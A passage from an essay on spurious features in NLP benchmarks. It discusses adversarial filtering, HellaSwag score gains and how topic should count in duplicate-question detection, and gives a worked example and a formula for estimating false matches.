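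They describe an arms race in which builders filter datasets more aggressively and larger models then solve them. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, scores rose from 47% to 93%. They attribute such gains to models finding subtler cues, but better common sense would also raise scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

Much of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want a test that a model can't pass without combining words, while their critics are also thinking of models that people will use, which need to know what is usually true. Dataset builders can serve both aims by balancing the test set more strictly than the training set.

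### What to do about topic

Both sides would usually agree that the corpus an example comes from shouldn't predict its label, and a dataset builder loses little by removing that link.

Topic is harder to deal with than corpus because it is not spurious in the causal sense, since questions on different subjects can't be duplicates. Joshi and colleagues argue that when a label really depends on a feature, we should not require the feature to be uninformative or the model to ignore it. Reweighting would also be wrong here, because it would assume that questions on different topics are duplicates as often as questions on the same topic, and there are no duplicates on different topics to weight.

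How much topic should count depends on the use. Suppose a website has a million questions on 20 equally common topics and wants to find duplicates of a new one. About 950,000 of the questions are on other topics, and a model that uses topic can correctly reject nearly all of them. This is useful, and a model trained only on negatives matched by topic might do it badly. The other 50,000 questions share the new one's topic, so the model needs more than topic to recognise the duplicates among them.

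If the model wrongly accepts 0.1% of the questions on other topics and 1% of those on the same topic, the website gets 950 false matches of the first kind and 500 of the second. If the website's search engine has already restricted the candidates to the right topic, only the 500 remain, and topic is of no further use. A benchmark that reports the two error rates separately lets each user work out the result for their own collection:

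false matches = unrelated pairs on other topics × first error rate + unrelated pairs on the same topic × second error rate
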